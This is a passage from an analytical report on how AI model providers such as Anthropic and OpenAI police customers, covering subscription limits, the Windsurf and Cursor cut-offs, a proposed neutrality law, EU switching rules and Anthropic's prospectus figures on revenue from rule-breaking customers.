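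Anthropic's motive may have been partly competitive, because outside tools compete with Claude Code, which subscribers could keep using within their plans. The June plan contains evidence for and against this. It would have moved some of Anthropic's own software to the separate credit, including the command that runs Claude Code automatically from a script, which suggests Anthropic was worried about the cost of automation, whoever made the tool. But Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its customers that running Claude Code inside Zed would also count against the credit, even though a person might be typing the instructions. A developer using Claude Code in Anthropic's own interface would have kept the cheaper rate for much the same work.

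Anthropic's retreat also shows that a subsidy alone doesn't lead to stricter rules. OpenAI's subscriptions were heavily discounted too, yet OpenAI lets subscribers who opt in spend their allowance in approved partner tools, according to *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. Competition for developers probably helps explain the difference, and perhaps Anthropic's pause, although the company's notice gives no reason for it.

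### OpenAI's limits on cards and devices

OpenAI had its own capacity shortage in the autumn. On 11 September, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that demand for the new Astra model had strained the company's systems. When the $200 plan reopened, new subscribers got a smaller allowance. OpenAI planned to halve usage for existing subscribers from 30 October, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026). After a backlash, it dropped the cut and doubled the limits on all three of its Pro plans on 30 October (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

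At about the same time, OpenAI began to limit how many paid subscriptions one person could hold. In July, OpenAI's help page had stated that a second account needed only its own subscription. By 1 November, according to ctsd's *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), OpenAI had capped the number of paid subscriptions per device and per payment card, without publishing the caps. Logging out of one account does not make room for another. The limits cover every personal plan from the cheap Go plan to the $500 Pro plan, according to *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网).

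The limits target people who buy several cheap plans instead of one expensive one. By Manifest's figures, five $20 plans would give someone $500 to $1,000 worth of tokens for $100. Larger allowances make this more tempting, which would fit the timing of the limits, although OpenAI has not connected the two decisions.

ctsd, a German IT consultancy, considers the motive commercial and legitimate, but objects to presenting the limits as a measure against abuse. It also warns that they can catch honest customers. A small college or advertising agency may have put several employees' accounts on one card, and those employees could lose access without warning.

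OpenAI does give a safety reason for its related rule on account sharing, arguing on its help page that policy violations are more likely when several people use one account. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify the new limits, which restrict one person's use of several accounts.

Within a week of ctsd's article, users began reporting that OpenAI had closed their accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports, which date from 7 November, as unverified. They concerned free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200 Pro subscriptions. Most of the users said they had received no email. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) adds that OpenAI rejected some users' appeals within minutes, and that one user was in its access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

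OpenAI's support account replied that it could not discuss individual accounts in public and directed users to the appeals process. It did not confirm a wave of closures or give a cause. According to Sina's article, users thought the worst-affected accounts included those that shared cards, resold API credits or were suspected of copying OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. OpenAI can also suspend accounts used from countries it doesn't serve. So even if the closures happened as described, it would be wrong to count them all as enforcement of the new limits.

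### Do providers police cost more closely than harm?

Anthropic's April change is a fairly clean test of the earlier arithmetic, which predicted that providers would stop objecting to heavy use once the customer paid full price. Anthropic did stop objecting. An OpenClaw agent could do the same work with the same model at metered prices, including anything dangerous it might do on its owner's computer. A safety rule would not normally work this way, because paying more does not make a harmful product acceptable.

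Providers also applied their cost rules widely and without outside help. Anthropic changed the billing for all subscribers who used third-party tools, and OpenAI applied its caps across its personal plans. By contrast, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear, only after a consumer group published the bear's conversations.

The contrast may reflect providers' motives, but it may also reflect how hard each violation is to detect. A provider can count tokens, payment cards and devices automatically, whereas recognising a harmful product may mean reading long conversations and knowing who the user is. A provider that cared equally about cost and harm would still catch more people sharing subscriptions than selling unsafe toys. Heavy use can also harm other people, since one customer's agents may slow the service for everyone else when capacity is short.

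A fairer comparison would hold the difficulty of detection constant. For example, researchers could compare how quickly a provider acts on credible reports of resale with how quickly it acts on credible reports of harm. No provider publishes the response times needed for this comparison.

Rules made to control cost can still help safety. Limiting accounts per card makes it harder to return after a ban, and prohibiting resale makes it harder to hide behind another customer. But OpenAI's new caps apply to ChatGPT subscriptions, while startups build products on API accounts, so the caps would not have stopped FoloToy from opening another API account.

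Providers can also use pricing instead of enforcement to control costs, but not to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that from December the company is measuring ChatGPT and Codex use together in tokens. The more closely an allowance matches what each task costs, the less a provider needs to care whether a person or a script used it.

### Could credits come with a safety check?

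The subscription disputes provide little evidence of how providers treat startups on free credits. None of the startups in the earlier safety cases is known to have been using credits when OpenAI intervened. The arithmetic suggested that a provider might be stricter while a subsidy lasts than after the money is spent. Testing this would require enforcement records that separate subsidised accounts from full-price ones, which Anthropic's published total of banned accounts does not do.

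It is also unclear whether any credit programme requires a safety review. The entry conditions that cloud companies advertised in 2024 were mainly commercial, such as a startup's age, funding and investors. These help a company pick startups that may become large customers, but they provide little information about who the product might hurt.

A startup's application for credits would be a good time for the provider to ask how its product will comply with the usage policy. The startup is already describing its business, and the provider has no obligation to grant the credits. The startup may also have few users, so changing the product would cost less than after launch. The provider could release some of the credits immediately and the rest once the startup had shown, for example, how a toy responds to an hour of conversation with a child. OpenAI stopped reviewing every application built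 on its models in 2022, but a credit programme with a few hundred startups would need far fewer reviews.

The main weakness of this idea is that a startup could avoid the review by paying for ordinary access or taking credits from a provider that asks fewer questions. Startups with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. The review would therefore work best on careless founders who don't realise their product is dangerous, and the provider would still have to monitor the product after launch.

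## Does lock-in give providers power, and do they use it for safety?

Lock-in gives providers power over the companies that build on their models, but the best-known uses of that power did little to protect the public. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding startup, because OpenAI was reportedly buying it. In 2026 OpenAI told Cursor, a larger coding company, that it would end its access after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it, but reversed the decision three months later. Both customers stayed in business because they also offered other providers' models, but those models did not make up for losing one that their users wanted.

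### What makes a model hard to replace?

Suppose a startup's contract-review software contains 60 sets of instructions, and its engineers have adjusted each one until a particular model followed it reliably. If adapting and retesting each set for another model takes two days, switching takes 120 working days and costs $96,000 at $800 a day. If the new provider saved the startup $5,000 a month, it would take more than 19 months to recover that cost. The current provider can therefore charge more than its rivals, or demand changes to the product, without much risk of losing the customer.

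AI coding tools can do part of this rewriting, so the cost is probably falling. But someone still has to judge whether the new model's answers are good enough, and for a legal product that may mean paying lawyers to read them.

Switching providers can also be hard for reasons unrelated to instructions. Users may ask for a model by name, especially programmers, who often have strong opinions about which one writes the best code. A new provider may not have enough spare computing capacity to take on a large customer within days. And a customer that promised to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount still owes the unspent part if it leaves, unless the contract allows otherwise. If it committed to $1 million for the year and has used $400,000, it would owe the other $600,000.

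Multi-homing lowers these costs by spreading them out. The startup tests its instructions on two or three models from the start, and a model router (software that chooses a model for each request) can then redirect traffic when one provider fails or raises its price. Cloud companies make this easier by selling several developers' models through one account and one bill. They may also sell a model whose developer has stopped supplying the startup directly. For a simple product, switching can take seconds. FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear, let owners change the bear's model on a website.

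### How many companies use several providers?

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. That figure probably overstates how many could easily switch providers, because several of the models may come from one provider, and a company that writes code with one model and answers customers with another can't necessarily swap them.

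Menlo Ventures reported in July 2025 that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched providers in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the provider they already used, and the rest had changed nothing.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, cites Menlo's figures to show that OpenAI's share of spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. (Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic.) These figures don't establish that there was much more switching, because shares can change this much in a growing market without any customer leaving. Suppose a provider earns half of a $3.5 billion market, and the market grows to $8.4 billion. If the provider keeps its existing revenue but wins none of the new spending, its share falls to 21%.

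So new customers can choose freely, while most existing ones stay with their provider. Neither survey measured how many startups could move a live product within a week, as they would have to after a sudden cut-off.

### Windsurf lost most of its Claude access in under a week

Windsurf makes a coding agent, which writes and edits software on a user's instructions. By April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and on 5 May news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold the company directly.

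Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025) describes how the company, which Cognition later bought, coped with less than a week's notice. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but could not find enough in time to meet demand. It stopped giving free and trial users direct access to the Claude 3.x models, though they could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own API key, which meant opening an Anthropic account and paying Anthropic themselves. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative.

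The substitutes kept Windsurf running, but according to Ramzanali and Rajan, some frustrated users left for its competitors. Although Windsurf used models from several providers, it still depended on Anthropic because many of its users wanted Claude.

Anthropic gave commercial reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said on stage that week, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also mentioned limited computing resources and wanting to focus on lasting partnerships.

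A capacity shortage may have forced Anthropic to limit some customer's access, but Anthropic chose to cut off Windsurf because of who might own it next. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Anthropic gave no safety reason, and the cut-off did not make anyone safer, because a Windsurf user with an Anthropic key could still send the same request to the same model.

OpenAI's purchase then collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. On 14 July, Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company. Two days later, Windsurf told its paying users that they had direct access to Claude again, now with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The interruption had lasted about six weeks.

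Ramzanali and Rajan stress that Anthropic had a second reason to weaken Windsurf, which competed with its own Claude Code. This motive looks less important because Anthropic restored Windsurf's access under the ownership of Devin's maker, even though Devin also competes with Claude Code. Anthropic seems to have objected more to OpenAI as an owner than to Windsurf as a competitor, although the extra capacity Kaplan expected from Amazon may also have contributed to the restoration.

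### OpenAI gave Cursor notice, then changed its mind

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, lets users choose among several providers' models. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor's new owner therefore builds Grok, a family of models that competes with OpenAI's.

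On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It also says that OpenAI was giving the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but would not supply future models, including the soon-to-be-released Astra.

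The company said it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service." It based this on two earlier breaches. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The market research firm IDC notes in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything, but argues that Cursor's new ownership gave OpenAI grounds for concern. SpaceX now owned both Cursor and Grok. Programmers using Cursor generate many model outputs as they write, correct and review code, and those outputs would be valuable training data for Grok.

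Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that the two teams were talking. In a statement quoted by the technology site tbreak, he recalled that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first users and said, "we've trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business."

Cursor's users had less to fear than Windsurf's. They had more than ten weeks to prepare, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that many would not need to change anything yet. After the cut-off, they could have kept using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor with their own API keys. IDC warned that these keys would not replace Cursor's own billing, its choice of model for each task or its close integration with OpenAI's models. But Cursor also offered Claude, Gemini and Grok, including a Grok version it had released jointly with Musk's AI team in July.

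OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build that week, and its users gained access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the agreement will make Astra available to more developers and businesses.

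OpenAI's announcement on X did not describe the new protections, so it is hard to judge which company conceded more. If SpaceX accepted strict, verifiable limits on training with OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI used the threat of withdrawal to get the security it had asked for. If the limits are weak, OpenAI may have decided it wanted the business. Relations between the companies had not improved much in the meantime, although Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded, had failed in May.

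OpenAI's startup fund had also led an $8 million investment in Cursor in 2023, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. An earlier section suggested that a provider might be more patient with a customer it partly owns, but OpenAI still gave Cursor notice. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the investment was small for a $60 billion company and SpaceX had already bought Cursor by then.

### Why Anthropic stayed with Cursor

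Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor. xAI was Cursor's customer, so Anthropic had used its position as Cursor's supplier to stop a rival. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as gatekeeper.

That criticism is fair as far as competition goes, but the method targeted only one user. Cursor's other users kept Claude, so Cursor didn't lose the rest of its business. The same ability would be useful for safety, since it would let providers stop a dangerous user without closing down the startup that serves them. It requires the startup to identify its users, or at least to help the provider block one.

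By August, xAI's parent owned Cursor outright, yet Anthropic did the opposite of what it had done to Windsurf. Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. IDC thinks this influenced Anthropic's decision and may have mattered more than competition from Cursor and Grok. Anthropic had been short of capacity for much of the year, so annoying a supplier would have been risky.

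Suppose, for example, that cutting off a customer would cost a provider $50 million in profit and carry a one-in-five chance of losing computing capacity that earns it $1 billion. The expected loss from the capacity would be $200 million, four times the loss from the customer. The provider would be reluctant to confront the customer even if the customer brought in hardly any revenue.

Anthropic also had business reasons to stay. Cursor was a popular way to use Claude, and OpenAI's departure would have given Anthropic a chance to win more of Cursor's users. IDC's explanation is an inference from Anthropic's behaviour, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. But Anthropic would be just as reluctant to leave if Cursor broke a safety rule, and nobody outside the two companies could easily tell.

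### How could outsiders tell safety from rivalry?

Rivalry explains the Windsurf cut-off well, and Anthropic came close to saying so. The reported block on xAI also seems to have been motivated by competition, though xAI's admitted use of OpenAI's outputs for training gave Anthropic some reason to worry that xAI might train on Anthropic's outputs too.

OpenAI's notice to Cursor is harder to classify because it mixed several grounds. OpenAI mainly complained about broken contracts and distillation, which are breaches of commercial terms. It also said that a model trained on its outputs may lack its safeguards, but SpaceX could still have built Grok without those outputs. Two of OpenAI's other reasons were closer to safety. It said that it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to provide for "safety at scale", and that Astra gave it a new level of accountability for how customers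 used its technology. Astra is exceptionally good at hacking, so OpenAI had good reason to care who was using it and whether their employer would enforce the rules.

IDC argues that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor, a leading alternative to OpenAI's Codex, would also have made Codex more attractive. OpenAI would have lost revenue from Cursor, but might have recovered some of it from users who switched to Codex or used their own API keys.

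The option for developers to use their own keys undermines any claim that Windsurf was a dangerous product. In Cursor's case, it partly supports OpenAI's position, because a developer with a key has a contract directly with OpenAI, which IDC notes could make misuse easier to trace and act on. But the developer would still be working inside SpaceX's editor, so keys alone would not necessarily stop SpaceX from collecting the outputs.

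The text of the December agreement would be the most useful evidence of OpenAI's motive. Limits on training would mean that OpenAI mainly wanted to protect its models from copying. Rules on identifying users, reporting attacks and blocking dangerous accounts would suggest that safety mattered more. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had asked for the same protections before it gave notice, as a company worried mainly about misuse normally would. A company that wanted to weaken a competitor would have less reason to ask.

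Comparisons with other customers would also help. Rivalry is a poor explanation if OpenAI demands similar protections from companies that handle as many outputs but have no rival model, and a more likely one if it demands them only when a competitor buys a customer. OpenAI did not publicly object when Cursor helped release a Grok model in July, before the takeover was complete, but its contract may not have allowed it to leave then, so its silence is weak evidence.

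In the Windsurf case, Anthropic's records could show whether it reduced capacity for other customers of similar size that week, and whether it would have accepted a promise to keep Claude's outputs away from OpenAI. Refusing such a promise would imply that Anthropic wanted to deny OpenAI a product, not just prevent copying.

These cases don't show whether lock-in makes products safer, because nobody alleged that Windsurf's or Cursor's product was harming people. The closest evidence comes from AI Dungeon. Its maker added a filter at OpenAI's demand while it depended on OpenAI, but allowed material that OpenAI prohibited once it had other models. This is consistent with dependence encouraging compliance, but it is only one company's history.

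Cutting off customers for competitive reasons may even weaken safety enforcement. A startup that sees Windsurf lose Claude within days has good reason to add a second and third provider, even if it follows the rules carefully. If a provider later finds a safety problem, it can no longer count on the difficulty of switching to make the startup comply.

### Should providers have to treat customers alike?

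Ramzanali and Rajan propose a legal duty of neutrality for providers. Lawmakers have imposed similar duties on telephone companies and broadband providers, and English courts applied one to inns as early as the fourteenth century. Under their proposal, a provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality of service. It would also have to treat outside customers fairly relative to its own products and the companies it has invested in.

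Ramzanali and Rajan attach draft legislation with a general rule and several specific bans. Providers could not charge customers for switching or for using several models at once, give their affiliates priority when computing power is scarce, or use a customer's private business information to compete with it. They would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to action by the Federal Trade Commission or case-by-case antitrust suits, because it would cover every provider and leave less room for legal challenges.

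Ramzanali and Rajan base their case on conflicts of interest as well as on Windsurf. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal technology company, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other startups that sell legal software built on its models. They offer no evidence that it has done so. They also answer the argument that competition between providers makes regulation unnecessary. They argue that a provider that leads for only a few months can still do lasting damage, because small early advantages grow quickly. This is plausible, given that Windsurf spent six weeks without normal access to Claude.

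The most serious objection is that a duty to serve could discourage justified cut-offs. A customer accused of breaking a safety rule could sue, claiming that the provider had tolerated the same conduct elsewhere. Even a provider that expected to win would have to consider its legal costs. In the earlier example, confronting the small startup cost the provider $10,000 less than ignoring its breach, so an expected cost of $15,000 from lawsuits would reverse the decision. Large customers are more likely to sue and can afford better lawyers, so the duty could add most to providers' reluctance to confront the customers they already hesitate most to cut off.

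Ramzanali and Rajan anticipate part of this problem. They accept that providers may refuse to serve criminals or limit spammers, and the draft contains exceptions for sanctioned companies, compliance with other laws, and fraud and security incidents. But the fraud exception is badly worded, because it says only that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. Read literally, this excuses a provider from preventing fraud but does not permit the provider to cut off a fraudster. The main text makes clear that they meant to permit this, and a drafter could easily fix the wording.

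Many breaches of usage policies are neither malicious nor illegal, which makes cut-offs harder to defend. FoloToy was probably careless, and the chatbot that imitated a presidential candidate told voters it was an AI. Under the general rule, a provider would have to show that such cut-offs were reasonable and that it treated similar customers the same way.

That burden could also do some good. The draft prohibits giving any customer an "undue or unreasonable preference", which might cover leniency towards a large account. If a startup lost access for something a bigger customer was allowed to do, it could use the rule to demand an explanation. Selective enforcement would then carry a new legal risk, provided the startup could find out how the provider had treated the other customer.

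A narrower law might avoid much of the trouble. It could require providers to give a minimum period of notice before ending service because of who owns a customer or might buy it, while letting them suspend customers immediately for documented safety breaches. This would have given Windsurf more time without protecting a company like FoloToy. It would not settle a case like Cursor's, where the new owner's record of broken contracts was part of the reason for leaving. But OpenAI gave ten weeks' notice in that case, and the two sides used the time to reach an agreement.

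### What EU law requires when a customer switches

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already sets rules for switching between cloud services. The rules cover "data processing services", a broad category that includes software a provider runs for customers over the internet. Access to a hosted model probably falls within this category, although the definition was written with ordinary cloud computing in mind.

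A contract cannot require a customer to give more than two months' notice before leaving. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running meanwhile. If meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to justify the delay. The customer must also have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than the switch directly costs it, and after that it may not charge for switching. These limits don't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer that committed to a minimum spend may still have to pay.

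These rules address only a small part of what makes models hard to replace. A startup can take with it the data it put in and the answers it got out, but not the provider's model. The contract-review company would still need 120 working days to adapt its instructions.

The rules also protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, not those whose provider cuts them off, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. A European startup in Windsurf's position could have used them to move its data to another company, but they would not have extended its access to Claude.

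## Do customers who bring in more revenue get more lenient treatment?

Model providers have good financial reasons to be more lenient with the customers who pay them most, but no public evidence establishes that they are. Anthropic provided the closest thing to a measurement in autumn 2026, when it told investors that customers it had caught breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue. That figure does not show whether Anthropic tolerated the breaches or found them late. On two well-known occasions, Anthropic gave up revenue to keep a rule, but neither involved a startup with a harmful product.

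### What Anthropic told investors about rule-breakers

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus listing the risks to its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue in that period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

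Anthropic did not name the customers behind the $1.7 billion, which could come from 170 customers paying $10 million each or 1.7 million paying $1,000 each. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. The estimate doesn't show how many of those 250 broke a rule, or how many startups did.

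The estimate also combines safety breaches with commercial ones, so it includes both startups with dangerous products and companies that resell access without approval. Training other models on Claude's answers, which is one kind of commercial breach, probably contributed little. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Even at a generous $1 an exchange, that would have brought in $16 million, about 1% of the lower estimate. Resale and use from countries that Anthropic does not serve could account for much more, but Anthropic has given no breakdown.

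The $1.7 billion may also overstate how much Anthropic earned from forbidden uses, because the estimate appears to count everything these customers paid. If a software company spends $20 million a year and one of its teams spends $10,000 of that on a forbidden use, the estimate could count the whole $20 million.

Meta's internal estimate for banned advertisements was higher, about 10% of revenue, but the public learned of it only through a leak. Anthropic published its figure in a document where investors can sue over misleading statements, which is a reason to take the figure seriously. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to choose a low number, since a clear warning protects it if revenue later falls.

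### Did Anthropic tolerate the breaches or find them late?

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) describes the estimate as revenue that Anthropic recorded before it limited or ended the accounts' access. Anthropic books revenue as it provides the service, so it can record months of revenue from a customer before anyone notices a breach. If that description is right, Anthropic eventually restricted every customer in the estimate, and the estimate excludes any large customer whose breaches Anthropic knowingly tolerated.

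Even for customers who did lose access, the estimate doesn't distinguish revenue received before Anthropic discovered the breach from revenue received afterward. Suppose a customer pays $1 million a month, starts breaking a rule at the beginning of January and loses access at the end of June. That customer adds $6 million to the total whether Anthropic discovered the breach at the start of June and let it continue for one month, or discovered it at the start of February and let it continue for five.

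Anthropic's own account supports late discovery as the explanation. The company said it had expanded its systems for spotting and restricting violators in August and September, and expected their share of revenue to shrink. It also warned that the estimate might change as better monitoring uncovered activity it had missed, and that some users could return through replacement accounts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and a monitoring team could easily fall behind such fast growth.

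Late discovery isn't necessarily innocent, though, because a provider decides how hard to look. In Hua and Spier's model of online platforms, described earlier, a company can profit by not looking. Anthropic strengthened its enforcement only in the last two months of the period, shortly before it made its accounts public. It may have chosen to lose doubtful revenue before selling shares rather than explain the loss to new shareholders afterwards.

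Pressure from the US government may also have mattered. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), citing the prospectus, reports that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and that Anthropic suspended them for every customer until the department relented. Anthropic also admitted that its export compliance had sometimes failed and that third parties had evaded its controls. If the work in August and September was mainly a response to this, it would have focused on where customers were and who owned them rather than on what their products did to people.

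Anthropic probably already has the records to answer much of this question, since it presumably had to match a list of violators with their bills to produce the estimate. It could publish how many days it took to restrict access after discovering a breach, broken down by customer size.

Such a comparison would have to look at each kind of breach separately. Suppose a provider takes one day to act on payment fraud and 30 days to resolve a dispute about a product's safety, for every customer. If 90% of small customers' breaches are fraud and the rest are safety disputes, small customers wait 3.9 days on average. If only 10% of large customers' breaches are fraud, large customers wait 27.1 days. The provider would seem about seven times as patient with large customers, even though it treats all customers alike.

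### What does enforcement cost a provider?

Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth, but it did not estimate when or by how much. Some of the customers it flagged may fix the breach and stay.

Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought in about $28 billion, $11 billion more than the $17 billion Anthropic earned. That gap is nearly five times the most that the flagged customers paid over the nine months, so enforcement can explain only a small part of it. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests other causes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), including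 disappointing models, problems over data retention and a seasonal dip in use.

Enforcement may also have cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest, because the company was short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. A provider that drops a customer during a shortage frees machines for someone else. If the customer pays $1 million a month and the provider can sell the same capacity to others for $900,000, dropping the customer costs the provider $100,000 a month. Similarly, when Meta removed a scam advertisement, the next bidder took the space.

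This advantage could disappear. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that it must pay much of its cloud spending no matter how little its customers use. If Anthropic ends up with idle machines, nobody will be waiting to take a dropped customer's place, so dropping the customer in the example would cost nearly the full $1 million a month. Anthropic's strictness during a shortage is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave with spare capacity.

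### How much does Anthropic depend on its largest customers?

Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters' reporting of the prospectus before its public release. Revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so each customer paid about $550 million. The prospectus did not name them. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not who the customer is.

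Some investors have guessed that the two are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but nobody has confirmed this. Both sell Claude to programmers, who are among its heaviest users. If the guess is right, Anthropic's largest customers were also well placed to leave, because both products offer models from several providers.

A 12% customer could also be a cloud company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models. If Anthropic's accounts treat the reseller as the customer, that one customer could be serving thousands of startups. Anthropic would then have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the cloud company, but no good reason to tolerate a breach by any particular startup.

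In the earlier arithmetic, a one-in-twenty chance of driving away a customer that pays $550 million a year is an expected loss of about $28 million in annual revenue, before subtracting the cost of serving that customer. For a customer that pays $10 million a year, the same chance is an expected loss of $500,000.

The two shares may have changed considerably since 2025. A customer that kept paying $550 million a year would have provided little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But by September, Anthropic's existing customers together were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. A customer whose spending grew at that rate would still be very large.

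Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments, who can leave or cut their use with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than the $11.6 billion it had earned in the previous three months.

Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts could make enforcement easier, because a customer that owes the money anyway gains less by leaving over an enforcement demand. However, a suspended customer may well refuse to pay for a service it cannot use. The effect on enforcement depends on whether the contract requires the customer to keep paying when its own breach caused the suspension.

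OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable figures for its largest customers. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, says that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI's comes mostly from consumers. A million people paying $20 a month bring in $240 million a year, but each accounts for only $240 of it. OpenAI therefore probably depends less on any one customer than Anthropic does, although its business sales could still depend on a few.

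### Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic has never offered Claude in China, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic then barred any company in which owners from China or another unsupported region hold a majority stake, directly or indirectly, wherever the company operates. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been more than 4% of its revenue that year.

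This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a rule. But the rule concerns who owns a customer, not what its product does, so a company with a Chinese majority owner loses access to Claude even if it only makes a harmless tutoring app. Anthropic publishes its Supported Regions Policy separately from its usage policy.

The change protected Anthropic's business as well as national security. Anthropic said that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to serve their country's military or to help train competing models. According to Zhou, Anthropic's prospectus also warns that new American rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China, so Anthropic may have given up some revenue in 2025 that it expected to lose later anyway.

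A rule for a whole category of customers is also easier to apply than a judgement about one of them. When a startup commits a safety breach, the provider usually has to decide whether the company did something wrong and tell its chief executive to remove a profitable feature. Anthropic didn't have to do either to apply its rule on Chinese-owned companies.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense put more money at risk. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The department later insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

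In late February 2026, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. In March, Anthropic's executives told a court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Anthropic therefore risked losing many times the contract's value by keeping its limits.

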